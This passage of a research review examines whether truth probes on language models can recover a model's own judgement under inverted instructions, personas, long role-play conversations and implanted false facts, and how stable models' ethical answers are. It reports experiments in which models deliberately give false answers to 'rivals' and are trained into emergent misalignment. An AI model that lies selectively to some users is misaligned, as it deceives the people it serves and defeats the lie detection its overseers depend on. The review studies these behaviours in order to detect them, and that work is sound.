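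Freezing a probe isn't always better than retraining it. Jayabahu also applied mixed probes from the original game to a version in which the model had to infer the digit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on that version reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the model represents the same information differently in the new task, and a retrained one can fail because it has learned something else. Reporting both probes' results makes it easier to tell which has happened.

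### How much the recovered signal shows

The most important limit of Jayabahu's main result is that the secret digit appears in the prompt. A probe that recovers the digit may be detecting a copy from the prompt, which is very different from detecting a fact the model learned in training.

The version with an inferred digit partly addresses this. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and sets the digit to 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated digit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting the result of a calculation. But the models Jayabahu tested on this version played the game poorly. In a second Gemma run, the model gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals and correct answers to 73.3% of allies, so the evidence about reliable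 inversion still comes from stated digits.

The mixed probes also had more training data, roughly 700 trials against 350. The extra examples could explain some of their advantage, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. But the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Too little data usually produces a mediocre probe, while these ally-trained probes were almost perfectly reversed.

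A probe may also read a signal that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In an instructed model, the same kind of push moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals when the digit was 1 only between 37% and 52%. Pushing along the ally-trained direction moved this rate between 16% and 93%. The mixed probe's direction was thus better for reading the truth but had less influence on the answers, possibly because the ally-trained direction is closer to the signal that selects the answer.

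In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested recalled facts in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They told it to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and followed this with true and false statements. Because the user expects false statements, the researchers counted the true ones as lies. Their labels therefore follow the prescribed answer, and a probe that followed only the facts would have an AUROC near 0.

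Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they did not consistently track either the facts or the user's expectation. A probe trained on the dishonest-persona set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, as if it had partly learned truth with the labels reversed. A probe trained on all the researchers' datasets did well on each, including the dishonest-persona set.

This is almost the reverse of the opposite-day experiment. Lampinen and colleagues trained on both kinds of prompt with factual labels and looked for a direction that follows the facts, whereas Ying and colleagues used labels that reverse under the dishonest persona and found a direction that reverses with them. A model can contain both directions at once, as the two-number example shows. Training on both kinds of prompt can therefore reveal whether a model still represents the truth, but only if the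 labels are factual throughout.

Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along their most general directions slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it. Like Jayabahu's results, this suggests that the direction that works in the most settings isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answers.

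### The precedent of negated statements

Earlier work had found a similar problem with negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-30B using affirmative statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". At three late layers, the probes were 81–83% accurate on new scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones, which is below chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative scientific facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

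Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions. A general truth direction, G, points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction, P, does so for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones, as if the "not" were missing. They approximate a statement's activations as

activations = topic average + t × G + t × n × P

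where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The step from false to true is then proportional to G + P for affirmative statements and G − P for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of G and P, and it fails on negated statements if P has too much weight. Training on both kinds separates the two. In Llama-3-8B and several other models, the general direction then classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, including those on topics left out of the training data.

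Jayabahu notes the parallel with instructions. If n is +1 under a straight instruction and −1 under an inverted one, t × n is the prescribed answer, and P becomes the direction that tracks it. This gives one way to interpret the reversed truth directions described earlier. Suppose that G and P are at right angles and P is three times as long. In coordinates along G and P, the step from false to true is (1, 3) under a straight instruction and (1, −3) under an inverted one. The cosine similarity of these steps is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the two directions look nearly opposite, but the component along G still separates true from false in the same way.

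The nearly opposite directions that Campbell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found in later layers are therefore compatible with an unchanged judgement. They are also compatible with those layers no longer representing the judgement, in which case the cosine similarity would be −1. Because real activations are noisy, it is hard to distinguish a weak truth signal from none by comparing directions alone. A mixed probe tests this more directly.

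### Layers and neutral instructions

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probe was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it worked well only in the middle layers.

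They traced this to the balance between the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in the closely related Llama-3-8B, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction pattern reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

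A probe trained on simple statements fails on negated statements in early layers but works in later ones, while under inverted instructions it fails in the later layers. Researchers who probe only one layer could miss either failure or mistake it for a property of the whole model.

Poulis and colleagues also found that an instruction can change a truth direction without asking for wrong answers. They compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present. Directions found with differently worded evaluation questions were closely aligned with each other. At the layers where truth was readable, the difference between the two conditions remained when both prompts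 ended with the same punctuation mark.

A change in direction between a bare statement and an inverted instruction is weak evidence that the model's judgement has changed, because any instruction might have a similar effect. Even asking whether a statement about Paris is correct might change the direction, but that wouldn't show that the model had changed its view of where Paris is. A fairer comparison would replace the bare statement with a straight instruction of about the same length and form as the inverted one, such as "Answer with your real answer".

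### From a probe to a judgement

Even a probe that gives the right results under every instruction may not be measuring the model's own judgement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including "commonly believed", "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". Telling the model to invert its answers doesn't remove this ambiguity. "The earth orbits the sun" still matches textbooks, so a mixed probe could be tracking that match.

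The distinction between what most people accept and what a model is disposed to treat as right matters little in practice for settled facts. It matters more for ethical questions, where the two could differ.

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a deeper objection, using the example of someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does. Drawing on work by Jacqueline Harding, they suggest that a pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it could in principle be wrong.

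In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is not in Japan" receive opposite verdicts. It should be uniform, meaning that researchers can read it in the same way across subjects. The model should also use it in producing its output.

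Inverted instructions bear mainly on uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that if a truth direction were flipped for some subjects, researchers would have to decode it differently for those subjects. By the same reasoning, a direction that flips with the instruction is a poor candidate for a belief, because researchers would have to know the instruction to interpret it. A direction found with mixed training is more uniform, but pushing activations along Jayabahu's mixed direction had only weak effects, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

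Other work is more encouraging. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four tests and found that large models did well on accuracy and that pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training the probes on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Ying and colleagues found that their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including facts about fictional worlds and simple ethical judgements. These results make it more plausible that models have some stable judgement that probes can read, although an inverted instruction is a harder test of whether the model uses it.

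Uncertainty can also make a probe and an answer disagree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had not been told to answer falsely. Most disagreements occurred when the probe, the model or both had low confidence. On two of three datasets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

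A trained probe can also be more accurate than the model, because the probe has learned from labelled examples. On one set of factual claims, the probe for GPT-J was 71% accurate, while the model's own answers were at chance (50%). A model told to invert its answers may answer "False" when the probe's output is "true". This disagreement is good evidence of an unchanged judgement only if the model reliably gives the right answer when asked normally.

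### What a sound test would need

A better experiment would start with facts that the model recalls from training and answers correctly in a fresh conversation. Each fact would appear in a true and a false statement, with and without "not", and under a straight and an inverted instruction of similar length. The answer letter "L" would mean true in half of the prompts and false in the rest. Across the resulting 16 versions of each fact, truth, wording, prescribed answer and output letter would not vary together.

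The probe's training labels would match the truth in all 16 versions, and a comparison probe would have the same number of examples from straight prompts only. The researchers would then freeze both probes and test them at every layer, on new topics and on inverted instructions with new wording. They would report results separately for each instruction, which Jayabahu's records do not allow. Questions on which the model fails to invert are also useful. The prescribed answer then differs from the model's actual answer, so these questions can show which one a reversed probe tracks.

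The remaining step is to change the truth signal before the model answers and see whether the answer changes. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial, which cannot distinguish a change in the model's judgement from a general bias towards one answer. Comparing the model's answers under the two instructions can separate them. The table shows the expected results if researchers push the activations of a false statement towards "true" and the model normally complies with both instructions.

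| Effect of the push | Answer under a straight instruction | Answer under an inverted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the judgement that the model uses | "False" becomes "True" | "True" becomes "False" |
| Favours the answer "True" | "False" becomes "True" | stays "True" |
| Changes a signal that the model does not use | stays "False" | stays "True" |

If the mixed probe worked under both instructions and the push had opposite effects on the two answers, that would be strong evidence that the model keeps its judgement and inverts it to produce the answer. If no mixed probe worked at any layer, the judgement might have changed, or the model might store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. None of the experiments above includes all of these steps. Lampinen and colleagues' mixed probe comes closest for recalled facts, and it would be most useful to add new wordings of the instruction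 and a push applied before the model answers.

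## Do personas and long conversations change more than a bare instruction does?

When told it was opposite day, Gemma 3 27B got most questions wrong, but a probe trained on both plain and opposite-day prompts still tracked the facts. When Lampinen and colleagues applied such a probe to longer conversations in which the model takes on a role, the probe's output reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that its models could play Charles Darwin or Marie Curie convincingly with little change in how they represented truth.

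### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues took their two main conversations from earlier research. The first is about whether the model is conscious. In the second, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers placed these prewritten scripts before each test question, as if Gemma had written the model's replies. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

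| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Opposite day had changed answers about general facts the most, but the conversations barely changed those answers and mainly affected answers on their own topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong. The percentages could come from a set of only nine questions, but even with so few, a guesser would score zero only about once in 500 attempts. Always giving the same answer wouldn't produce a zero either, because "Yes" is right about half the time.

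The result for consciousness is again weaker, because 36.4% on about 22 questions is still consistent with guessing and the correct answers are disputed.

The probe's readings followed the same pattern. Right answers to general questions still scored higher than wrong ones, but wrong answers scored higher on questions about each conversation's topic. This reversal appeared at nearly all the layers where the probe worked. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it doesn't depend on using replies written by another model.

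Variations on the experiment suggest that it matters whether the model has been making strange claims as a speaker. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth according to which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect, so strange claims in the prompt are not enough on their own. When the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly moved. They moved somewhat more with a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the tested model, but still much less than in the conversations.

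The change was also partly reversible. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its own earlier replies. The probe's readings on chakra questions then moved considerably, but not fully, back towards the facts. Unexpectedly, the probe also separated right from wrong answers to general questions less clearly after this exchange, although Gemma still got 94.8% of them right.

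Gemma's 12B version showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4B version changed little. Larger models may adapt more to a role, or the 4B model may make less use of a long conversation. Three sizes from one model family are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A conversation can also change the effect of intervening on a model's activations. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations and pushed along it just before the answer, which made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely.

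These results do not quite show that a conversation changes more than an inverted instruction does. The probe kept working on opposite-day prompts only because its training data included such prompts, and that data contained nothing like the two conversations. A probe trained on some role-play conversations might also work on others, but the researchers did not test this.

A more basic ambiguity is that the probe could have learned to track either the facts or what the current speaker takes to be true, since the two coincide in all the training examples. On opposite day, the speaker is still an assistant that takes Tokyo to be in Japan and has agreed to say otherwise. The two differ only when the speaker is mistaken, as in the chakras conversation.

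A third possibility is that a probe picks up the content of the conversation and little of the model's view of it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Gemma with one on a separate model that only converts text into numbers and plays no character. When the prompt included "you must lie", the true-false readings reversed on both models. A reversal is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has adopted a role or changed its judgement.

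### False claims that a historical persona would believe

Historical personas can help separate what is true from what the speaker believes, because figures such as Darwin held many views now known to be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. "Era-believed" statements are now known to be false, but the persona would have accepted them. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which refers to a substance physicists once thought filled space. "Era-false" statements are ones the persona would also have rejected, such as a claim that light cannot pass through glass (an invented example).

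A probe that tracks only present-day truth should score both sets of false statements alike, whichever persona the model is playing. If the model has taken on Darwin's view of the world, scores for the statements people believed in his time should move towards "true", while scores for those considered false even then should not.

Raw probe scores are hard to compare across models, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

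calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On the calibrated scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. Suppose the average raw scores for false and true statements are −4 and +4. If training raises a statement's raw score from −2 to −1.6, its calibrated score rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a lift of 0.05.

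The comparison covered three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers written in character. Character training first taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in that voice. The third kind used a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, to make the model behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

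To test the model's commitment to a false claim, the researchers started a conversation in which it had already made the claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often it stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training | Lift in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
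|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed how the model spoke far more than which claims it defended when challenged. The model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's mistaken claims when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65% of the claims that were true both in the persona's time and today, so it didn't back down from everything.

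The lifts in the table are not fully comparable. The character training figure is how much further era-believed statements rose than era-false ones, at layer 30. The emergent misalignment figure is the rise in statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, at layer 56. At layer 56, character training gives +0.20, closer to the +0.28 for emergent misalignment. The layer 56 comparison is probably better, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text worked no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at Llama's layers 24 to 30. The 56% defence rate is also an average over 13 kinds of false statement, including ordinary factual errors.

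An inverted instruction leaves the trained model unchanged, so none of these three methods is much like it. A persona prompt is closer. The researchers used one to tell the model who it was, when it lived, how it spoke and what it could not know. The model then answered every identity question in character, but it defended claims that people believed in the persona's era even less often than it did after persona fine-tuning.

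Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, but one of their findings complicates this. At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, by 1.88 for era-false statements but only 0.91 for era-believed ones. At layer 56, the difference between the two was 0.86, with the same sign for all 15 personas. When the model plays Darwin, the probe still classes Darwin's mistakes as false, but as less false than other mistakes on the same topics. After persona fine-tuning, one analysis at layer 56 found a similar difference and another found none.

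In Llama, part of the difference has little to do with the particular persona. Models were also shown 32 questions and answers about a persona's life that did not name the person. This produced a difference of 0.88 in Llama. Facts about the other personas' lives produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.33. Most of the effect in Llama may therefore come from a general impression that the speaker belongs to the past. But in Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive difference.

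### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) | Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen 3 8B |
| Source of the role | A conversation in which the model makes the claims itself | A description of a character, facts about its life, or training |
| Test topics | Consciousness and chakras | Outdated science and history |
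| Probe trained on | Plain and opposite-day questions | Plain true and false statements |
| Probe read at | The "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | The end of a statement in the user's message |

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Larger Gemma models changed more, so a 70B Llama model should have changed a great deal if size were decisive. However, Llama and Gemma may differ in other ways.

The difference in how the probes were trained would also predict the opposite result. A probe trained only on plain statements should be easier to mislead, but that probe's output barely changed. When Lampinen and colleagues left opposite-day examples out of the training data, their probe's output still reversed in the conversations in much the same way.

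Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they also scored their statements in the model's turn. Where they read the probe could have mattered, because a model might represent its own claims differently from a user's.

A better explanation is what the context says about the claims being tested. The chakras conversation contains a long argument for chakras in the model's own voice, while the Darwin prompt describes a careful Victorian naturalist and never mentions the aether. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that do assert the claim, on the same Llama-3.3-70B. For each false fact, such as "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane", they had another model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and kept the most effective one.

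With these prompts, ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The main exceptions were blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. So a prompt that argues for a claim can reverse the probe readings, while a description of Darwin barely shifted them in the same model. The comparison is not exact, because Slocum and colleagues read their probes at layer 35 and trained them on quiz answers in chat format.

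Stating a false claim in the prompt may not be enough to make a model believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed short false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. They translated its middle-layer activations into words and found that words like "false" and "mistaken" came up well above their normal level. They then trained the model on documents about many other false facts, each with its fact in the prompt. After this training, a new false fact produced no more of these words than a true one did. However, the trained model gave up such facts more readily when challenged than models trained on one false fact at a time.

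The untrained Qwen model seems to register a stated falsehood as false, whereas the probes on Llama classified well-argued falsehoods as true. The difference may come from the prompts, but it may also come from the methods, because a model could represent a claim the way it represents true statements and still be able to produce the word "false".

The topic also matters. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used prompts as short as "Respond as an American conservative Republican", which assert nothing about any issue. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them, with a persona, to disputed statements on subjects such as climate change and election fraud. The probes' truth ratings shifted towards the persona's politics, and probes for morality gave similar results.

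The personas also changed how the models associated ordinary words. With no persona, how "liberal" a word was in Llama-3.1-8B's activations was almost uncorrelated with how "good" it was (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.75 under the liberal persona, while under the conservative persona "good" correlated with "conservative" instead (0.79). Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

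The probes in this study were trained without persona examples, so they may partly have tracked the answer the persona would give. Still, the results suggest that contexts shift truth readings most when they argue for the claim being tested or when the claim is already disputed. The consciousness conversation meets both conditions, and the chakras conversation meets at least the first. A prompt about Darwin followed by a question about the aether meets neither.

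### Role-play or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their reversals as role-play, an idea from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Murray Shanahan is an author of both papers. On this view, a language model has no beliefs of its own, and even the helpful assistant is only a character. For example, an assistant built before the 2022 World Cup may name France as the reigning champions because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have done so.

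Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false statement by how the model's answers vary. If the model is making something up, its answer will change each time someone regenerates the reply. If it is playing an honest character who has wrong information, the answer will stay much the same. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but will tell different things to people who know different things.

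Much of the evidence fits role-play. In the scripted argument, the readings switched sides each turn to match the speaker, which would be odd for a belief. Replaying someone else's script changed the readings about as much as a real conversation did. Clearly labelled fiction changed them little, and one turn of self-criticism undid part of the change. Models playing historical figures also retracted the figures' mistakes while staying in character.

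The case for belief change starts from a weakness in the role-play account. If it is "role-play all the way down", as Shanahan and colleagues put it, then the assistant's statement that Tokyo is in Japan is role-play too, so calling the chakra answers role-play doesn't distinguish them from the model's ordinary answers. Ordinary judgements are distinctive because they show up in the model's answers, reasoning and activations, and a conversation can change all three, just as people change their minds after an argument and sometimes change them back.

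Models can also shift without an assigned character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Measured by the actions it chose, its position changed in 40.6% of cases. The debaters were instructed to defend a side, which is a kind of role. Grok 4 had no such instruction when it read long texts by political and historical figures, but it still changed 27.2% of its political positions. Some of these changes would probably have occurred anyway, since answers to contested questions vary. The researchers did not examine activations, so their results concern what models say and do.

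Challenging the model seems a natural way to decide between the two accounts. Slocum and colleagues gave models a false claim, either in a prompt or by training them on thousands of documents that treated it as true. They then told the models that something they had learned was false and to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained models usually kept it unless it was blatantly wrong. The researchers conclude that prompting had not changed the models' underlying beliefs.

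That conclusion is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. Someone who has just accepted a claim on weak grounds may really believe it for a few minutes, then drop it at the first good objection. The model may also take the instruction to use common sense as a request to stop playing along. Challenging a model tests how firmly it holds a position, but doesn't show whether it held a different one all along.

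A less direct test counts against the simplest form of the role-play account. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model documents stating that Qwen3 wrongly believes some claim, for example about the biochemistry of lipoic acid. A model that only predicts its character should then make the character's mistake. With the documents in the prompt, Qwen3-32B agreed that Qwen3 holds the false belief but still answered correctly itself. After training on such documents, it made the mistake more often, especially when told to role-play Qwen3, though less often when the mistake could harm the user. The model's own knowledge evidently limits which errors it will act out, at least when the prompt describes the error in the third person.

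Probes can provide more direct evidence if their training includes cases in which the context misleads the model. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 false facts and 20 true facts that they had implanted, and 20 facts that they had not. They used factual labels, trained on all but one fact at a time, and tested the probes on the remaining fact. These probes could classify prompted falsehoods as false, although ordinary probes had classified most such falsehoods as true in the larger model. The new probes missed only some of the most plausible false facts implanted by training.

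As on opposite day, mixed training recovered facts that an ordinary truth probe had reversed, which suggests that a persuasive prompt leaves some trace of the original judgement. The trace may be something else, though, because the researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a statement seemed. A model could mark a claim as unusual without marking it as false. The same method could be applied to the chakras conversation by training a probe on several role-play conversations with factual labels and testing it on a new one.

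## How steady are ethical answers before any instruction to invert?

A model that answers "No" to every ethical question, and "Yes" to every one when told to give the opposite answer, has an item-level flip rate of 100%. That rate doesn't show that the model inverted its moral views, because its straight answers didn't reveal any. It would say "No" both to "Is it acceptable to read a friend's diary?" and to "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" Contested ethical questions have no answer key to expose this habit, so researchers need another check on the straight answers.

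Repeating the question doesn't help, since this model would say "No" each time, but asking the reversed question does.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with several hundred people on realistic dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their decision or advice flipped with the wording of the question. The people did not show this bias. The models showed it again on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Models with and without fine-tuning for chat behaved differently, so Cheung and colleagues concluded that the bias probably comes from post-training.

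### Four wordings of one dilemma

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas in medicine, finance, business, education, science, war and law. They worded each dilemma four ways and sampled each wording 30 times per model. They report 39,975 usable decisions, but 23 models could give at most 38,640, so the total must include some from three models they later excluded.

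In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a business that would be easy to rob. The model reads a proposal and must agree or disagree with it. The table shows the four proposals with invented results for one model.

| Proposal | Agrees | Counted as endorsing the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store to pay for the surgery | 9 of 30 | 30% |
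| They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery | 6 of 30 | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store | 3 of 30 | 90% |

Agreeing with the first or third proposal counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing with the second or fourth. The Syntactic Variation Index is the highest endorsement rate minus the lowest, here 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. It is 0 for a model that always endorses the action or always rejects it, and 1 for a model that always rejects the action under one proposal and always endorses it under another.

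The index averaged 0.52. It was at least 0.5 for 45% of model-dilemma combinations and below 0.2 for 13%. Chance accounts for a little of this, because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. A model that endorsed an action half of the time under every wording would still average about 0.19.

The eight small open models averaged 0.81 and the commercial models 0.36, a 2.2-fold gap. Elkins and Chun attribute the gap to commercial developers' greater investment in alignment and argue that the number of parameters cannot explain it. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because none of the open models has more than about 7 billion parameters. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this in their companion study of 16 models, the one with reversed questions described earlier, and say their results do not support claims about open models in general.

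The most striking figures come from the small open models under the two negative wordings.

| Wording | Endorsement, small open models | Endorsement, US commercial models | Endorsement, Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| Should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| Goal, even if it means doing it | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| Not the goal, if it means doing it | 97% | 61% | 49% |

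Elkins and Chun describe the 80% and 97% figures as models endorsing an action even when asked whether someone should not do it. They suggest that the models respond to words such as "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

In the raw answers, the small models disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time, so they may just lean towards "disagree". Ignoring the "not" would produce much the same result for this pair, but it doesn't explain the other pair. The models agreed with that pair's positive wording 46% of the time and its negative wording only 3% of the time, so they clearly reacted to the change.

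### Would a consistent person pass?

A person with settled views could also get a bad score on this index, because of the ambiguity of "should not" described earlier. In another of the 14 dilemmas, a pacifist parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a poorly paid one that fits their values. Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable would disagree with both "They should take the weapons job" and "They should not take the weapons job". The scoring would record 0% endorsement for the first answer and 100% for the second, giving an index of 1, the worst possible. This dilemma was among the four with the highest average index.

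The wordings that include a goal add a different problem. Unlike "They should rob the store", "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" implies that robbery is the only way to save her. Someone could accept the longer wording and reject the shorter one because the family might borrow the money. People may also reject "They should not save their daughter" because it sounds monstrous, whatever they think of robbery.

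Elkins and Chun address both problems in the companion study. They treat only the "should" and "should not" wordings as a test of negation, and they treat the resulting endorsement rates as upper bounds. Endorsement still rose sharply in the four small open models they tested, from 24% to 77%. It rose from 25% to 34% in US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% in Chinese ones.

Two people also read 198 of the models' replies, including the short reasons, and classified how each described the action. Only one reply described it as permissible but not required. This suggests that the gap between "should" and "should not" explains little of the instability. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons, and the format did not prompt them to mention a middle position.

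The human coding also shows that the forced answers overstate support for the action. Of the 102 replies scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it. The reasons contradicted the decision in 13% of all replies and in 32% of those from small open models. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of replies actually supported the action under "should" and 26% under "should not". These are averages over all the models, so opposite shifts in different models could cancel out, but they suggest that a model's reasons may be steadier than its choice between two words.

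In the study's dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small open models had endorsement rates of 100% under both "should" and "should not". Under the study's scoring, this means that the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Those answers are consistent, so Elkins and Chun are wrong to take them as a sign that the models ignored the negation.

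### Separating a stance from a habit

When a model answers "no" to a yes-no question, it rejects a proposition, produces a particular word and chooses an option from a particular place in the prompt. Any of the three could drive the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied them separately in 1.35 million single-question conversations with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang tested the models in 23 configurations, most of which differ in how much the model reasons before answering.

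The 20 dilemmas come from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. The main results use 18 of them, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

The basic unit is a flip pair, two questions that differ in a single word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the rule-breaking course, and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. If *a* is the share of "yes" answers to the first and *o* the share to the second, Huang's formulas reduce to

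stance = a − o

bias = a + o − 1

A model that firmly approves has *a* = 1 and *o* = 0, so its stance is +1 and its bias is 0. A model that says "no" to everything has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. Elkins and Chun calculated this same bias for "should" and "should not", and got −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese models.

Huang also varied the order of the options, ending some prompts with "yes or no" and others with "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The figures below are invented.

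| | Options printed "yes or no" | Options printed "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "approve" (a) | 20% | 40% |
| "Yes" to "oppose" (o) | 10% | 30% |
| Stance (a − o) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bias (a + o − 1) | −0.70 | −0.30 |

The average of the two biases, −0.50, is the effect of the word, here towards "no". Half the difference between them, −0.20, is the effect of position, here towards the option printed last. In the first column, "no" comes last, so the two effects add up to −0.70. In the second, "yes" comes last, so the position effect cancels part of the word effect. The stance is +0.10 in both columns, which means the model slightly favours the action even though it answers "no" to most of the questions.

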